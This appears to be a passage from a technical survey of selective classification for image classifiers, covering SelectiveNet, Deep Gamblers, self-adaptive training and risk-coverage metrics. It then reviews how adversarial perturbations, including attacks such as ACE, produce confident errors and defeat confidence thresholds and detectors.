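With the coverage corrected, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86% on CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax response and 1.08% for Monte Carlo dropout. That is about 69 errors among the 8,000 accepted test images, compared with 84 and 86. On photographs of cats and dogs at the same coverage, SelectiveNet's risk was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for softmax response and 0.55% for Monte Carlo dropout. On SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, the three methods were level at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly ahead at 80%.

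The design also works when the network predicts a quantity instead of a class and so has no softmax to threshold. When predicting the strength of concrete samples at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had a mean squared error of 30.5, compared with 35.5 for dropout.

The evidence that each coverage needs its own network is mixed. Geifman and El-Yaniv took networks trained for one coverage and moved the threshold to reach another. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, while the one trained for 90% had 0.51%, which suggests that training for the target coverage helps. But at 80% and 85% coverage, the network trained for 90% had the lowest average error of the five they tried, although the differences were small. Most of the gain over softmax response at those coverages therefore did not depend on training for the exact target.

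They also drew a two-dimensional map of the shared body's outputs. The aeroplanes, ships and birds that SelectiveNet rejected were mixed together, whereas an ordinary network kept even its rejected images fairly well separated. They suggest this may be because SelectiveNet uses less of its capacity to tell rejected images apart.

### Betting on the answer

SelectiveNet needs extra heads and, in principle, a new network for each coverage. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds one output to an ordinary classifier and uses the same network for every coverage.

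The idea comes from a horse race with m horses, one for each class. A gambler bets a share b_i of their money on each horse i and keeps a share r in reserve. A winning bet pays o times the stake. If horse y wins, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by o b_y + r. Wealth multiplies from race to race, so the best long-run strategy maximises the average logarithm of this factor. In the classifier, each image is a race, and the m + 1 softmax outputs are the bets and the reserve. Dividing the factor by the constant o gives the loss

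−ln(b_y + r/o)

A network that assigns all its probability to the right class has a loss of zero. If it assigns all its probability to abstaining, its loss is ln o, or 0.79 for o = 2.2, and if it assigns all its probability to a wrong class, the loss is infinite.

The payoff o must be between 1 and m. If it is below 1, even a bet on a certain winner loses money, so the gambler should never bet. If it is above m, betting evenly on all m horses makes a profit whichever one wins, so a reserve is pointless.

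With two classes, the best reserve has a simple formula. Let p be the larger posterior probability. A bet on that class returns p × o on average, so if p is below 1/o the gambler should keep everything in reserve. Above that point, the best reserve is

r = (1 − p) × o / (o − 1)

and the rest goes on the more probable class. With o = 1.5, the reserve is 0.6 at p = 0.8, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and 0.03 at p = 0.99. Keeping everything in reserve is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of t = 1 − 1/o. Above the threshold, ranking inputs by their reserve puts them in the same order as ranking them by p, so a perfectly trained reserve output adds nothing to a perfectly trained posterior.

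Liu and colleagues saw that one can calculate the best reserve from the class probabilities without training a network to output it. They argued that the real benefit of their loss is that the network learns a better internal representation of the images.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with o below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input unless it first had 100 passes of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tried values of o from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2, and 2.2 worked best. The resulting network could be used at every coverage, but finding it took about 40 training runs.

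In a test with artificial data, they trained a network on two overlapping clusters, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and then added a third around (5, −5). Their method rejected the new cluster much earlier than a score based on the entropy of an ordinary network's outputs. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it seems, because (5, −5) is on the line where the two known classes are equally probable, so a classifier with the correct posteriors would be unsure there too.

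### Training targets that change

Deep Gamblers uses the same payoff for every image, so the loss does not indicate which images are difficult. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) identifies them using the network's own predictions during training.

For each training image, their method stores a target t, which is the weight given to the labelled class. It starts at 1 and stays there for an initial period, since early predictions are unreliable. After that, each pass through the data updates it to

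t ← 0.9 t + 0.1 p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network currently gives to the labelled class. The loss for the image is

−[ t ln p_y + (1 − t) ln p_abstain ]

where p_abstain is the extra output. At t = 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. As t falls, the loss increasingly rewards abstaining.

Suppose an image is labelled "cat", but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.2. The target t falls to 0.48 after ten updates and 0.30 after twenty, when abstaining has more than twice the weight of answering "cat". If the network instead gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, t stays close to 1.

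Huang and colleagues originally developed moving targets for data with wrong labels. That version stores a target for every class, so it can replace a label as well as weaken it. When they assigned 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, the moving targets eventually matched the correct class for 94.6% of the images.

The next table gives the error rates, in percent, on accepted CIFAR-10 images.

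| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Part of the improvement has nothing to do with abstention, because Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training already made fewer errors at full coverage. They also rejected a larger share of the errors they did make. At 90% coverage, softmax response still accepted 38% of its network's errors, compared with 32% for Deep Gamblers and 29% for self-adaptive training. At 70% coverage, the methods differ by only a few images. Huang and colleagues copied the results for competing methods from the original papers instead of retraining all the networks, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

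### Does the learned score help?

In 2023 Feng and colleagues tested whether the selection heads and abstention outputs were responsible for these gains. They trained networks with the special losses, then ignored the learned score and applied a threshold to each network's softmax response. This lowered the selective risk on all their data sets and at all coverages. They concluded that the special losses help by producing a better classifier, and that the softmax response is better than the learned score for deciding when to abstain.

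This agrees with what Liu and colleagues had suspected about their reserve output. A learned score may also suffer from a shortage of examples. Modern networks classify nearly all their training images correctly by the end of training, which leaves a selection head few mistakes to learn from.

Feng and colleagues also added a term to the loss, the average entropy of the network's outputs multiplied by a constant. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes, so this term encourages the network to concentrate probability on fewer classes. Adding it lowered the selective risk further.

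A larger comparison makes all these rankings look less certain. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 44 data sets, including Feng and colleagues' combinations. Earlier comparisons had used at most seven methods and ten data sets, mostly of images, while this one also included tabular data. It measured the error rate on accepted inputs, whether methods met their target coverage, whether they rejected some classes more than others, and how they behaved on unfamiliar data. No method was clearly best, and most differences between methods were not statistically significant.

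ConfidNet, one of the methods Pugnana and colleagues describe, replaces the softmax response with a learned score. If a network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", its softmax response is 0.8, while the probability of the true class is only 0.15. The true-class probability would be a much better score, but computing it requires the label, so ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate it from the first.

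SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers are still the usual examples of abstention built into a network. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) presents both as background to its own training method.

### Comparing networks with different accuracy

The usual one-number summaries do not show whether a network is better at classifying or better at abstaining. In the ImageNet comparison by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But the transformer is more than 95% accurate at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL does not exceed 95% at any coverage. Someone who needs 95% accuracy and chooses by AURC would therefore pick the wrong network. Galil and colleagues recommend comparing the coverage that each network reaches at the required accuracy.

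AUGRC, the alternative to AURC that Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the formula

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ c × (selective risk at coverage c) dc

For a large test set with an error rate of r, this is equal to

r²/2 + r(1 − r)(1 − AUROC)

The first term remains even if the ranking is perfect, because the classifier has to accept its errors at high coverage. The second comes from errors ranked above correct answers.

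A network with an error rate of 5% and an AUROC of 93% has an AUGRC of 0.46%. Reducing the error rate to 4% lowers the AUGRC to 0.35%, while raising the AUROC to 95% instead lowers it to 0.36%. Because either improvement lowers AUGRC, researchers who want to know which one a method provides have to report accuracy and AUROC separately.

Galil and colleagues found that knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's output probabilities, improved AUROC more than any other training technique they examined. It helped even when the network being copied ranked its own answers poorly. Larger networks did not consistently rank their answers better. AUROC rose with size and accuracy in the DLA family but fell in the XCiT family.

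### Why classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot looked for the causes of poor selective performance. They compare a classifier with an ideal version of it that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy a at full coverage, the ideal version has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. In the earlier table of ten digits, a is 0.7. At 70% coverage, six of the seven accepted answers are right, so the gap between the real and ideal accuracy is 1 − 6/7, or 14 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the E-AURC.

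They bound this gap by a sum of five sources of error:

- ambiguous inputs, for which even the best classifier is sometimes wrong
- a network too limited to represent the best classifier
- scores that put inputs in the wrong order
- random variation in a finite test set
- imperfect training and changes in the data after training

Experiments support most of this list. The gap grew when Rabanser and Papernot added noise to artificial data, and it was larger for CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, large networks came closer to the ideal than small ones. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and combining five networks reduced it more.

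The formula is less useful as a numerical budget, because the bound can be far above the real gap. With two classes, 0 and 1, for example, the term for a limited network equals 1 for any input that certainly belongs to class 0 and that the classifier labels correctly, although such an input contributes no error. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the sources interact, since a larger network usually improves both the labels and the ranking.

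They suggest testing the ranking by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes from the first model's internal features and outputs. If the second model predicts those mistakes better than the original confidence score does, the ranking can still improve.

The same framework now extends to language models that may decline to answer, as in Davidov and colleagues' 2026 rule for stopping partway through an answer. Rabanser and Papernot ran preliminary tests on language models but left open-ended text for future work. Their measure requires each answer to be either right or wrong, which is harder to establish for a paragraph than for the label on an image of a digit.

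### Tests without an opponent

These comparisons use ordinary test images, images from a different source, or images with random corruption such as blur and noise. None tests an abstaining classifier on inputs chosen to fool it. A selective risk of 0.86% on ordinary photographs does not limit how many slightly altered photographs SelectiveNet would accept and mislabel.

Liu and colleagues mention adversarial attacks only as an area where their method might help. Huang and colleagues tested moving targets against perturbations of up to 0.031 in L-infinity distance, on a classifier trained with perturbed images. The moving targets raised its accuracy under attack by 1 to 3 percentage points. But this classifier had no abstention output, so they did not test whether an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted.

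Training the selection function does not by itself make it harder to fool. SelectiveNet's training images include flipped, shifted and rotated copies, but none altered to fool the network. The selection head, like the prediction head, computes its output from the pixels, so an attacker who knows the weights can calculate which small changes to an image will raise or lower that output. Researchers have since used small perturbations to manipulate SelectiveNet's confidence.

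## Why small perturbations produce confident errors, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere reported that changes too small to see could make an accurate image classifier fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

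minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change, and the second condition keeps every pixel value valid. Finding an exact solution is generally infeasible for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l, and adjusted the weight to look for a small change that still produced the wrong label.

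The search succeeded on every image and network they tried. They altered a random selection of photographs until AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes do far less harm than targeted ones. For one small digit classifier, targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused errors on all the training digits. Random noise of size 0.1 caused none, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of them. This explains how a network can do well on noisy test images and still be easy to attack.

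Szegedy and colleagues also found that images altered to fool one network often fool others, including some trained on entirely different examples. Between 2% and 87% of the altered images fooled the second network, depending on the pair of digit classifiers. An attacker may therefore succeed without access to the target network's weights.

These results do not yet show whether a selective classifier would accept the perturbed images. The search is for the nearest image that the network misclassifies, which lies close to the decision boundary, so a threshold on the softmax response might reject it.

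### Many small changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a simpler attack that produced errors with high confidence scores. The paper argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Consider a linear score, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε raises the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers the others by ε. If the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by

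ε × m × n

The change to each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, the score moves by about 10.5, enough to turn a confident answer into a confident error. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

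For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels, which indicates whether raising each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. Their fast gradient sign method adds

ε × sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

to the image, so every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction. It takes a single gradient calculation.

In their example, the method makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with ε = 0.007. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with the network's scores of 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. A selective classifier with a threshold of 0.90 would have sent the original photograph to a person but accepted the wrong label for the altered one.

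The next table gives the results on whole test sets. Maxout networks behave mostly linearly, and the CIFAR-10 limit applies to rescaled pixel values.

| Network | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
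| Maxout with adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

A change of 0.25 is visible on a digit, but people can still read the digit easily. The last row is for adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images and recomputing the perturbations as the network changes. Adversarial training prevented most of the errors, but the network was still confident in the errors it made.

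Linearity also explains why the errors are confident. If the raw output for the wrong class rises steadily along some direction, it keeps rising past the point where the label changes. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε for one image of a 4 and found that the raw outputs changed almost linearly and that the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. On the linear view, adversarial images fill broad regions, rather than the rare "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had thought were hard to find by chance. An attacker only needs to move far enough in roughly the right direction.

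Combining networks improves the ranking of answers on clean images, but it did not help much against adversarial perturbation. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those they altered to fool only one member.

### High scores for meaningless images

Networks can also give high scores to images that show nothing recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with random pixels, made random mutations, and kept whichever images a network scored highest for each class. Within 50 rounds, they had images for all ten digits that looked like television static but that a digit classifier scored at 99.99% or more.

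The same procedure worked less well on AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes. After 20,000 rounds, the median score was 21.6%, although the images for 45 classes scored at least 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved regular patterns instead of independent pixels, the median rose to 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these patterns contained a recognisable feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

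They also tried adding the meaningless images to the digit classifier's training set as an eleventh class. The retrained network recognised those images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the structure of a common type of network leads to extreme confidence. ReLU is the function max(0, z), which many networks apply after each layer. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its raw outputs are linear functions of the input within each region.

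Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each raw output is a straight-line function of α, and unless two classes have the same slope, the output with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin.

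For example, if the raw outputs in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for "cat" and 0.3α + 2 for "dog", then "cat" leads by 1 at α = 10, and its score is 0.73. At α = 50 it leads by 9, and its score is 0.9999. The score approaches 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical linear weights in any region. They add that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option would detect such inputs.

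This resembles the machine with two bell curves that outputs "B" with near certainty at x = 8, far beyond any training example. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. But Hein and colleagues needed to scale up random noise by a median factor of only 8.1 to make a CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the network still gave 99.9% of these images a score above 95%.

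Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Their outputs depend on the distance from the input to stored points and fade to zero far from all of them. Hein and colleagues prove that the softmax scores of such a network become almost equal far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked a simple RBF network for digits, whose outputs need not sum to one. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on these errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so a confidence threshold would have caught nearly all of them.

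That result is for a one-step attack that was not designed to raise the classifier's confidence. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data. They saw a tension between making models linear enough to train easily and nonlinear enough to resist perturbation.

### An attack on exact posteriors

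Bad probability estimates do not explain all these failures. Chow's rule makes the best possible use of a network's scores when they are true posteriors, but an example in which the posteriors are known exactly shows that altered inputs can still get high scores.

Take two equally common classes, A and B, and 1,000 features instead of one. Each feature has a mean of −0.1 in class A and +0.1 in class B, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A single feature is almost useless, since its sign indicates the right class only 54% of the time. Together, the features are very informative. The log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the posterior of B divided by the posterior of A, is

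log-odds = 0.2 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀)

For a typical input from class B, the features add up to 100 and the log-odds is 20, so the posterior probability of A is about two in a billion. The log-odds varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 6.3, and a classifier that always answers is wrong on about 0.08% of them.

If an attacker lowers every feature by s, the log-odds falls by 200s. With s = 0.1, the typical input has a log-odds of 0, so both classes have a posterior of 0.5 and Chow's rule rejects it. With s = 0.2, a fifth of each feature's ordinary random variation, the log-odds is −20, and the rule accepts the input and labels it "A" with the same near certainty as it had labeled it "B" before the attack.

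The next table gives the results for all inputs from class B. The rejection cost is t = 0.1, so the classifier answers only if the larger posterior is at least 0.9.

| Shift of each feature | Typical log-odds | Right answers | Rejected | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 89.1% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 36.4% |
| 0.15 | −10 | 2.7% | 8.2% | 89.1% |
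| 0.20 | −20 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Chow's rule never rejects more than about 27% of the inputs, because few of them fall in the narrow band where confidence is low. With true posteriors, the rule keeps selective risk below t, here 10%, but only for inputs drawn from the distribution that the posteriors describe. Under the strongest attack in the table, selective risk is almost 100%.

A stricter threshold does not help either. If the classifier answers only when the larger posterior is at least 0.999, it rejects about 2% of clean inputs and about 2% of those shifted by 0.2. The rates match because lowering every feature of the B inputs by 0.2 changes each feature's mean from +0.1 to −0.1, which gives the shifted inputs the same distribution as genuine A inputs. No score calculated from these features can separate the two.

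One objection is that if an altered B is indistinguishable from an A, "A" may now be the right answer. The example therefore needs a feature that still identifies the input as a B, as the shape of an altered panda does for a person. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model with such a feature. The feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and the changes allowed to the attacker are too small to reverse it.

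Adding this feature to the example changes the log-odds by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A typical altered B, whose strong feature still correctly indicates "B", has a log-odds of −20 + 2.9 = −17.1, so the posterior probability of the right class is about four in a hundred million. The one feature that the attacker could not change has little effect because the 1,000 weak features together are much more reliable in clean data.

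Tsipras and colleagues prove that every very accurate classifier in their model has this weakness. Suppose an input's weak features indicate "A" and its strong feature indicates "B". The input could be a genuine A whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of As, or an altered B whose strong feature is right, as it is for 95% of altered Bs. Answering "B" is correct for the altered inputs but wrong for the genuine ones, so each percentage point of clean error can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can therefore have at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy in both cases.

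More data would not change this, because the theorem also covers the ideal classifier for the known distribution. Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks may learn to rely on weak, easily altered features because those features improve accuracy on clean data, even though people may well be both accurate and robust on photographs. They do not claim that every real data set is like their model.

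Abstention could help in this example if the classifier instead rejected any input on which the strong feature and the weak features disagree. It would then reject about 5% of clean inputs, and an attacker could cause an accepted error only on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature was already wrong. However, the designer has to know which feature the attacker cannot change, and a classifier that used only that feature would make no more errors under attack than the abstaining one.

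The posteriors in this example are perfectly calibrated on clean data but give no protection, because calibration holds only for a particular distribution, which the attacker changes. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) measures the same effect in trained networks, where an attack can turn a small calibration error into a large one.

### The case for a threshold

A threshold catches some attacks. DeepFool, a popular attack, treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. It then stops, so the image ends up barely past the boundary.

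*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) used this weakness in a system that combines two checks. The first rejects an image if the ratio of the second-largest softmax output to the largest is above a threshold, as in the earlier reliability scores for neural networks. A high ratio means the network is unsure. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.5 rejected 11% of unaltered images and 95.5% of those altered with DeepFool.

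The second check uses activity inside the network. SafetyNet takes the ReLU outputs of a late layer and rounds each one to a few levels, for example "on" or "off". A separate classifier compares this code with codes from natural and adversarial images. Lu and colleagues found a trade-off between the two checks. The more confident an error was, the more abnormal its code tended to be, which made it easier to detect.

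That trade-off does not hold for every attack, so the two checks do not always complement each other well. Lu and colleagues tested them with attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the code detector. On CIFAR-10, 22.0% of the images produced by the DeepFool version were misclassified and passed the code detector. Adding the confidence threshold reduced this to 8.3%. On ImageNet, the threshold reduced the figure from 45.3% to 2.3%. It helped much less against an attack that changes only a few pixels, where the figure fell from 25.2% to 23.2%.

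Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, propose rejecting answers that are too confident. If an attack keeps running after the label changes, the softmax score soon reaches 1, but the raw outputs continue to grow. In one example, a network identified an arctic fox with a softmax score of 0.99. It classified three altered versions of the image as "radio", all with a score of 1, although their raw outputs differed greatly.

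Ozbulak and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on the raw output for each class. The limit is the 75th percentile among correctly classified training images plus a multiple of the interquartile range. With a multiple of three, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the limit can easily stay below it, and recommend it only as a first check that takes little computation.

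### Attacks that aim for confidence

The evidence for thresholds comes mainly from attacks that did not try to pass them. An adaptive attack aims for a high score as well as a wrong label, and the one that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 has a setting for this. For a target class t and raw outputs Z, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls as the target class's logit rises above the next-highest logit, until the gap reaches κ. With κ = 0, the attack aims only just past the decision boundary. With ten classes, a gap of 5 over every other class guarantees a softmax response of at least 0.94, and a gap of 10 guarantees more than 0.999. Raising κ usually requires a larger change to the image, so the attacker's limit ε determines how much confidence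 the attack can achieve.

Similar advice soon appeared in CleverHans, a software library of attacks for testing defences. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes how to run several attacks on each image and keep the best result. Against a classifier with a confidence threshold, the attacker should keep the most confident error for each image and spend the remaining computing time on images where no error has yet passed the threshold.

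Confidence also affects other kinds of detector. *ML-LOO* (2019) notes that one well-known detector failed when attackers varied the confidence of their adversarial images, so it tests its own method on images made with low, high and mixed confidence settings.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the broadest test of detectors, covering ten methods from seven recent papers. Some methods trained a second network to recognise adversarial images, some looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or the internal layers, and others blurred the image or added randomness to the network. For each method, Carlini and Wagner wrote a loss function that rewarded fooling the classifier and the detector together, and they defeated all ten. Some of the detectors forced them to make larger changes to handwritten digits, but the altered colour photographs still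 looked the same as the originals.

Two of the ten are close to methods already described. One measured how much a network's output varies under dropout, much like the Monte Carlo dropout score that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested. Carlini and Wagner remark that the method's inventors had turned to randomness because an adversary can easily control a network's confidence. An adversary could also control the variation, though this required a more carefully designed loss.

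Another detector, by Metzen and colleagues, read the network's internal layers, as SafetyNet does. SafetyNet was not among the ten, and its rounded codes make it harder for an attacker to calculate how to change an image. But SafetyNet's trade-off between confidence and normal internal activity does not hold for every detector. When Lu and colleagues attacked Metzen's detector on CIFAR-10, two of their attacks produced images with an average confidence of 95.7% and 96.7%, compared with 95.5% for unaltered images. The confidence threshold rejected 4.0% and 5.5% of these altered images, compared with 7.2% of unaltered images.

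### Measuring the threshold alone

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of adding a rejection threshold to an ordinary network. As a baseline for their own defence, they trained a network in the usual way and let it reject inputs with a low softmax response.

They set the threshold on clean images so that it rejected at most 1% of those the network classified correctly. The attacks then searched within ε for the change that gave the highest score to any wrong class:

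maximise f_k(x + δ) over all classes k ≠ y and all changes δ within ε

Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack, including some that used the network's gradients and some that used only its outputs. They restarted several attacks from many random points. For each image, they kept the most confident adversarial version that any attack found. Among images for which some version within ε passes the threshold, their robust error is the share with an accepted error.

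| Data set | Error on accepted clean images | L-infinity limit | Robust error with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.3 | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 2.6% | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.4% | 0.03 | 100.0% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the threshold lowered the error rate from 8.3% to 7.4%. Under attack, the error rate was 100%, although no pixel value changed by more than about 8 of 255 brightness steps. When the attack could instead change at most ten pixels, the robust error on the same network was 84.7%, and when it could change only a border three pixels wide, the robust error was 96.7%. When Stutz and colleagues started with random noise instead of photographs, small changes got 83.3% of the noise images accepted.

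A threshold that rejects only 1% of correctly classified images is lenient, and a clinic might accept many more rejections for greater safety. Stutz and colleagues also tried thresholds that rejected 2% and 5%, but found only slight improvements across the methods they compared.

Hein and colleagues' measurements suggest why a much stricter threshold would also fail. They altered CIFAR-10 test images by up to 0.1 in L-infinity distance and compared an ordinary network's confidence on the clean and altered versions. Confidence averaged 94.9% on the clean images and 100.0%, after rounding, on the altered ones. The AUROC for telling them apart by confidence was 3.4%, which means that in about 97% of pairs of one clean and one altered image, the altered image had the higher confidence. A threshold high enough to reject most of the altered images would also reject nearly all the clean ones.

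## Attacks on the confidence score that leave the label alone, 2021 to 2026

Ordinary adversarial attacks change the predicted label, but Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that an attacker can ruin a selective classifier without changing any labels. Their attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), alters images slightly so that the network becomes less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. Abstaining when confidence is low then no longer screens out the network's mistakes.

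### Moving images relative to the boundary

The softmax response is usually lowest near the boundary between two classes. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs labels an image of a dog "cat". The image probably lies just on the cat side of the boundary, so its score is low and a threshold rejects it. ACE moves the image deeper into the cat region, which raises its score. It also lowers the scores of correctly labelled images by moving them towards the boundary without crossing it. The mislabelled image can then score higher than the correctly labelled ones.

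ACE calculates how each pixel affects the score of the network's current label, then uses this to raise or lower that score in one step. If that step would change the label, ACE takes a smaller one.

ACE can make smaller changes to an image than an ordinary attack, which fails unless the image crosses the decision boundary. ACE only has to change the order of the confidence scores, and it does some harm as soon as one wrong answer ranks above a right answer that it used to rank below.

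Here are the ten digits from the earlier example, with invented scores after a fully successful attack.

| Image | Correct? | Score before | Score after | Threshold 0.90, before | Threshold 0.90, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.88 | answer | clerk |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.85 | answer | clerk |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.81 | answer | clerk |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.74 | answer | clerk |
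| 5 | yes | 0.92 | 0.66 | answer | clerk |
| 6 | no | 0.84 | 0.98 | clerk | answer |
| 7 | yes | 0.77 | 0.49 | clerk | clerk |
| 8 | no | 0.63 | 0.94 | clerk | answer |
| 9 | yes | 0.55 | 0.37 | clerk | clerk |
| 10 | no | 0.38 | 0.91 | clerk | answer |

The network gets seven of the ten answers right both before and after the attack. Before the attack, the threshold of 0.90 gives 50% coverage and no errors. Afterwards, only the three wrong answers are above the threshold, so coverage is 30% and selective risk is 100%. If the post office lowers the threshold to 0.85 to restore 50% coverage, three of the five accepted answers are wrong, so selective risk is 60%. The AURC rises from 0.108 to 0.629, the highest possible value with three errors in ten.

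Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves a loan only when its model is very confident that the applicant will repay. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender would raise the confidence scores of applicants who will default, and a lender that monitored only its model's accuracy would see no change.

Other kinds of monitoring might still catch the attack. In the table, coverage at the original threshold falls from 50% to 30%, and a post office would notice the extra work for its clerks. An attacker can try to hide this too. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant by Obadinma and colleagues that aims for a random confidence on each input. This variant does less damage but makes the scores look more natural as a group.

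### How far the ranking fell on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 images. The attacker knew the network's weights in the white-box tests. In the black-box tests, the attacker could only query the network for labels, and calculated the changes to the images on a stand-in ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks.

The next table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 69.1 means that selective risk, averaged over all coverages, is 6.9%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.005, which is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps. The last two columns give the AURC of a random ranking, which is about r, and of a ranking that puts every error first, which is r(1 − ln r), where r is the network's error rate.

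| Network | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

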